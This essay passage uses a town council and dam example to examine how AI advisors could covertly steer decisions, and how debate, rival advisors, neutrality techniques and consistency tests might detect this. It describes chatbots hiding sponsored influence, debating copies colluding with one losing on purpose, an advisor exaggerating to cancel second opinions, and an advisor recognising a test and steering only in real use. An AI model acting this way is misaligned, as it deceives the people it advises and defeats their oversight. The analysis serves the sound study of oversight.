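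A more skilled advisor is also harder to check. The chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used never learned which disclosure a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt. An advisor that can predict votes can also predict how a council will vote after a warning, and choose its answer accordingly. Today's models can already conceal their influence by giving up some of it. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to hide what they were doing, 41 percent of people still chose a sponsored book, about twice the share expected by chance. People's accuracy at identifying the sponsored books fell from 18 percent to under 10.

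Even if a warning worked as well against a superior advisor, the advisor's wording might still swing a close vote. In the earlier example, a wording that raised each councillor's chance of voting for removal from 50 to 60 percent gave removal a 73 percent chance of a majority. A warning that halved the effect would reduce that to 62 percent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also suspect that people get used to disclosures, so a notice might have less effect on a council that has read it every week for ten years.

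### Two advisors who argue

A second advisor might tell councillors what the first left out, which a warning can't do even if it makes them suspicious. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, because a false claim usually needs other false claims to support it, and the opponent only has to find one that the judge can check.

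Suppose one advisor says the dam is sound and the other says its concrete is swelling. The first replies that none of the forty core samples shows swelling, and the second says sample 14 does. The councillors could never have judged whether the dam was sound, but they can send someone to look at sample 14.

In 2018 this was untested beyond one experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, and the paper called for trials with real people as soon as possible. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent when two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, but went from 61 to 60 percent when a single copy argued for an answer picked at random.

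Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They recruited judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single advocate produced no improvement. Combining several people's judgments by weighted vote produced a larger rise, from 46 to 65 percent, which is encouraging for a council of nine. But debate gave weaker AI judges no consistent benefit, so the town shouldn't hand the judging to a weaker chatbot.

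These studies compare debate with a single advocate that is wrong about half the time. That comparison is fair if the council thinks its advisor may be working against it, but it doesn't show that two advocates are better than one advisor trying to give an accurate answer. Even with 58 percent correct, many answers are still wrong.

Ordinary rhetoric can also sway people who judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side's arguments had been rewritten to include jargon, extra length, fallacies, or repeated returns to an early point. This moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the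 figure doesn't measure the effect of ordinary wordiness. But training a debater to win would also select for rhetoric that sways judges.

Debate also works best on questions with a right answer, such as whether the concrete is swelling. Even then, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different arguments can lead to the same correct verdict. A debater can choose among them for some other purpose by selecting, framing and ordering true claims. A debate could therefore lead the council to the truth about the concrete while one debater also turned the council against the farmers.

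### When competition reveals more

Economists have extended the model of the prosecutor and the judge to several senders, and their results show when a rival helps. Suppose any advisor can add any information to what the council already has, but can't take away what another advisor has revealed. A set of tests is then unstable if some advisor would prefer the result of a more revealing set, because that advisor will add the missing test.

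In the earlier example, an advisor that wanted removal chose the seepage test, which led 60 percent of towns to remove their dams. A rival advisor that wants repair would add the scan, because then only the 30 percent of towns with faulty dams would remove them. The council would then learn whether its dam is faulty, even though neither advisor was trying to inform it.

If the rival also wants removal, it has no reason to add the scan, since that would halve the number of removals. Adding more advisors with the same aim doesn't help. Competing predictors under joint scoring have a similar weakness, because two that share an aim can tell the same lie.

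Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one sender with two that revealed information in turn, and found that the two revealed more in total.

The theory also assumes that each advisor can run any test. But a rival that wants repair will add the scan only if it knows the scan exists.

### Rivals that think alike

The most capable rival available to the town might well be another copy of the same advisor, or a system trained on much the same data. The debate experiments suggest this isn't always a problem. Both debaters were copies of one model, but they still helped people because each had instructions to defend a different answer. A copy can attack a bad argument that it would have made itself on the other side.

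A rival advisor that is a copy of the first can't point out something that neither copy knows. Suppose an advisor overlooks one serious danger in ten. Two advisors with unrelated blind spots would both overlook only one in a hundred, but two copies that overlook the same things would still miss one in ten. The council would also feel safer because it had heard both sides. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested debaters from different developers, so their results don't show how much of the possible benefit is lost by using copies.

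Instructions to disagree may also fail if both copies share a goal that outweighs winning. If both aimed to get the dam removed, they could stage an argument about sample 14 in which one lost on purpose so that the result favored removal.

A rival advisor with no such aim may still be too predictable to work as a check. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an advisor who knows that people may also ask a chatbot, and what the chatbot will say. People combine the advice with their own first guess, weighting each source by how much they trust it.

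Suppose the council thinks it should lower the water by 40 percent, the chatbot's answer is also 40, and the advisor's goal is 50. The council trusts every source equally and takes a plain average.

| Does the council ask the chatbot? | What the advisor says | Where the council ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| Always | 70 percent | 50 percent |
| Half the time, and the advisor can't tell when | 63 percent | 51.5 percent without the chatbot, 47.7 percent with it |

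Always getting a second opinion protects a council no better than never getting one, because the advisor exaggerates just enough to cancel it out. The advisor loses some control only when it doesn't know whether the council will ask for one. The council could therefore toss a coin after hearing the advisor to decide whether to ask, though in this example that moves the outcome by only about two points. A source the advisor can't predict, such as an engineer with her own measurements, would protect the council more.

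In this model, the advisor can name any figure, and nobody corrects for the exaggeration. An advisor restricted to true statements would have to rely on emphasis instead, which is less effective for some questions. But the way people combine advice in the model is realistic. In a forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, the 69 participants gave some weight to both AI systems and about a third of the weight to their own first guess.

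### Eight ways of being roughly neutral

The town could specify what kind of neutrality it expects and hold the advisor to that, instead of trying to catch it steering. Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques that work at three levels: a single answer, everything one system says, and the whole set of systems that people can use. The researchers rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what they learn.

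| Level | Technique | What it would mean for the dam | Where it rates poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The advisor declines to answer | Usefulness, control |
| Answer | Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the dam's age | Clarity, control |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | It answers and labels the answer's slant | Safety, fairness |
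| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer | Control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Farmers and householders each get an advisor that leans their way | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The town publishes a description of the advisor's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | The town can consult advisors with different slants | Safety, clarity |

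Pluralism probably appeals most to a council, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues add that a long list of views can overwhelm people and make a poorly supported one look as good as the rest. Avoidance can also steer people. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the system replies that the current share is 30 percent, the system may seem to endorse that share.

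Both kinds of transparency require someone to measure the slant. Fisher and colleagues knew of no tool built to score political bias, and they warn that a model asked to examine its own answers could make its biases worse. Disclosure would also fall short in the town, because labeling a slanted answer doesn't stop it from influencing people.

Uniform neutrality has only one poor rating. It would stop the advisor from telling the ninth councillor something different from the other eight, but not from telling everyone to remove the dam.

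OpenAI's rule against steering users with an agenda concerns the model's aim, while most of these techniques concern what the model says. Fisher and colleagues cite Anthropic's standing instructions to its models to avoid subjective political questions as an example of refusal. Withholding an opinion protects users' independent judgment, but it is little help to a council that still has to vote.

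Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes persuasion that uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest from manipulation that exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. If an advisor sincerely believed removal was best for the town and selected true facts to win a vote for it, that would seem to count as acceptable persuasion, even though the advisor would have made the decision.

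### Asking the same question in several forms

A practical advantage of uniform neutrality is that the council can test for it. The clerk could write one question in several equivalent forms, put each to separate copies of the advisor, and measure how much the advice differs.

The clerk might vary three things in the question about the dam: whether it asks for the chance that the dam is faulty or the chance that it is sound, whether it mentions repair or removal first, and whether it comes from a farmer or a householder. That makes eight versions. If 25 fresh copies of the advisor answer each version without seeing one another's answers, the clerk gets 200 answers. For each of the three things, the clerk can then compare the 100 answers given under one option with the 100 given under the other.

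The clerk also needs something to count, so each copy could state the chance of a fault and then say which option it would choose if it had to. The stated chance shouldn't change between wordings, apart from the switch between 4 and 96 percent. If 60 of 100 copies choose removal under one wording and 40 under the other, luck is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 800 answers for each wording, which is tedious for people but not for an AI.

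This test would have exposed the chatbots that favored a policy about twice as often when it was already in place. With a small change, it could also detect an advisor that chooses its answers based on the votes they will produce. The clerk would tell half the copies that the council leans toward repair and the other half that it leans toward removal. If the facts the copies mention depend on which leaning they were told, the clerk has good reason to ask why.

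A good advisor's answer may legitimately change with the wording of a question, because the wording can carry information. A farmer may also need an explanation that a householder doesn't. Someone therefore has to judge whether two forms of a question are equivalent, and people in the town may disagree.

An advisor that consistently slanted its answers the same way would pass the test. If Greubel and colleagues had put their question in eight forms to a chatbot instructed to promote the wrong fund, it would probably have promoted that fund every time. Comparing its answers with those of a copy without that instruction would have exposed the slant, because the same model identified the right fund in 99 percent of 1,000 trials when they asked it neutrally. But if the slant came from training, every copy would share it, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Every copy would also leave out the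 swelling concrete if the advisor lacked that information or tended to omit it.

A far superior advisor may also recognize the test. Two hundred similar questions about one dam look nothing like the questions of a worried council, and even a single copy might guess from a question's wording that it was one of a set. The advisor could then answer all of them consistently and steer only in the real meeting. The clerk could make this harder by running the test after the meeting and including the council's actual question, word for word.

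The council would have to look across many decisions to catch a small, steady slant. Holland and colleagues add such a check to debate. It looks for discrepancies that persist from round to round, because deviations too small to notice in one round can add up. A town could keep a similar record. If the advisor favored the cheaper option in 24 of 30 decisions, the chance of a count at least that high by luck would be about 1 in 1,400, assuming either option was equally likely to be the better one each time.

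That assumption is the weak point, since the cheaper option may really have been better in 24 cases. To find out, the town needs judgments that didn't come from the advisor. Each year it could have outside engineers answer a few of the same questions before they see the advisor's answers, then check whether the advisor's answers keep differing from theirs in the same direction.
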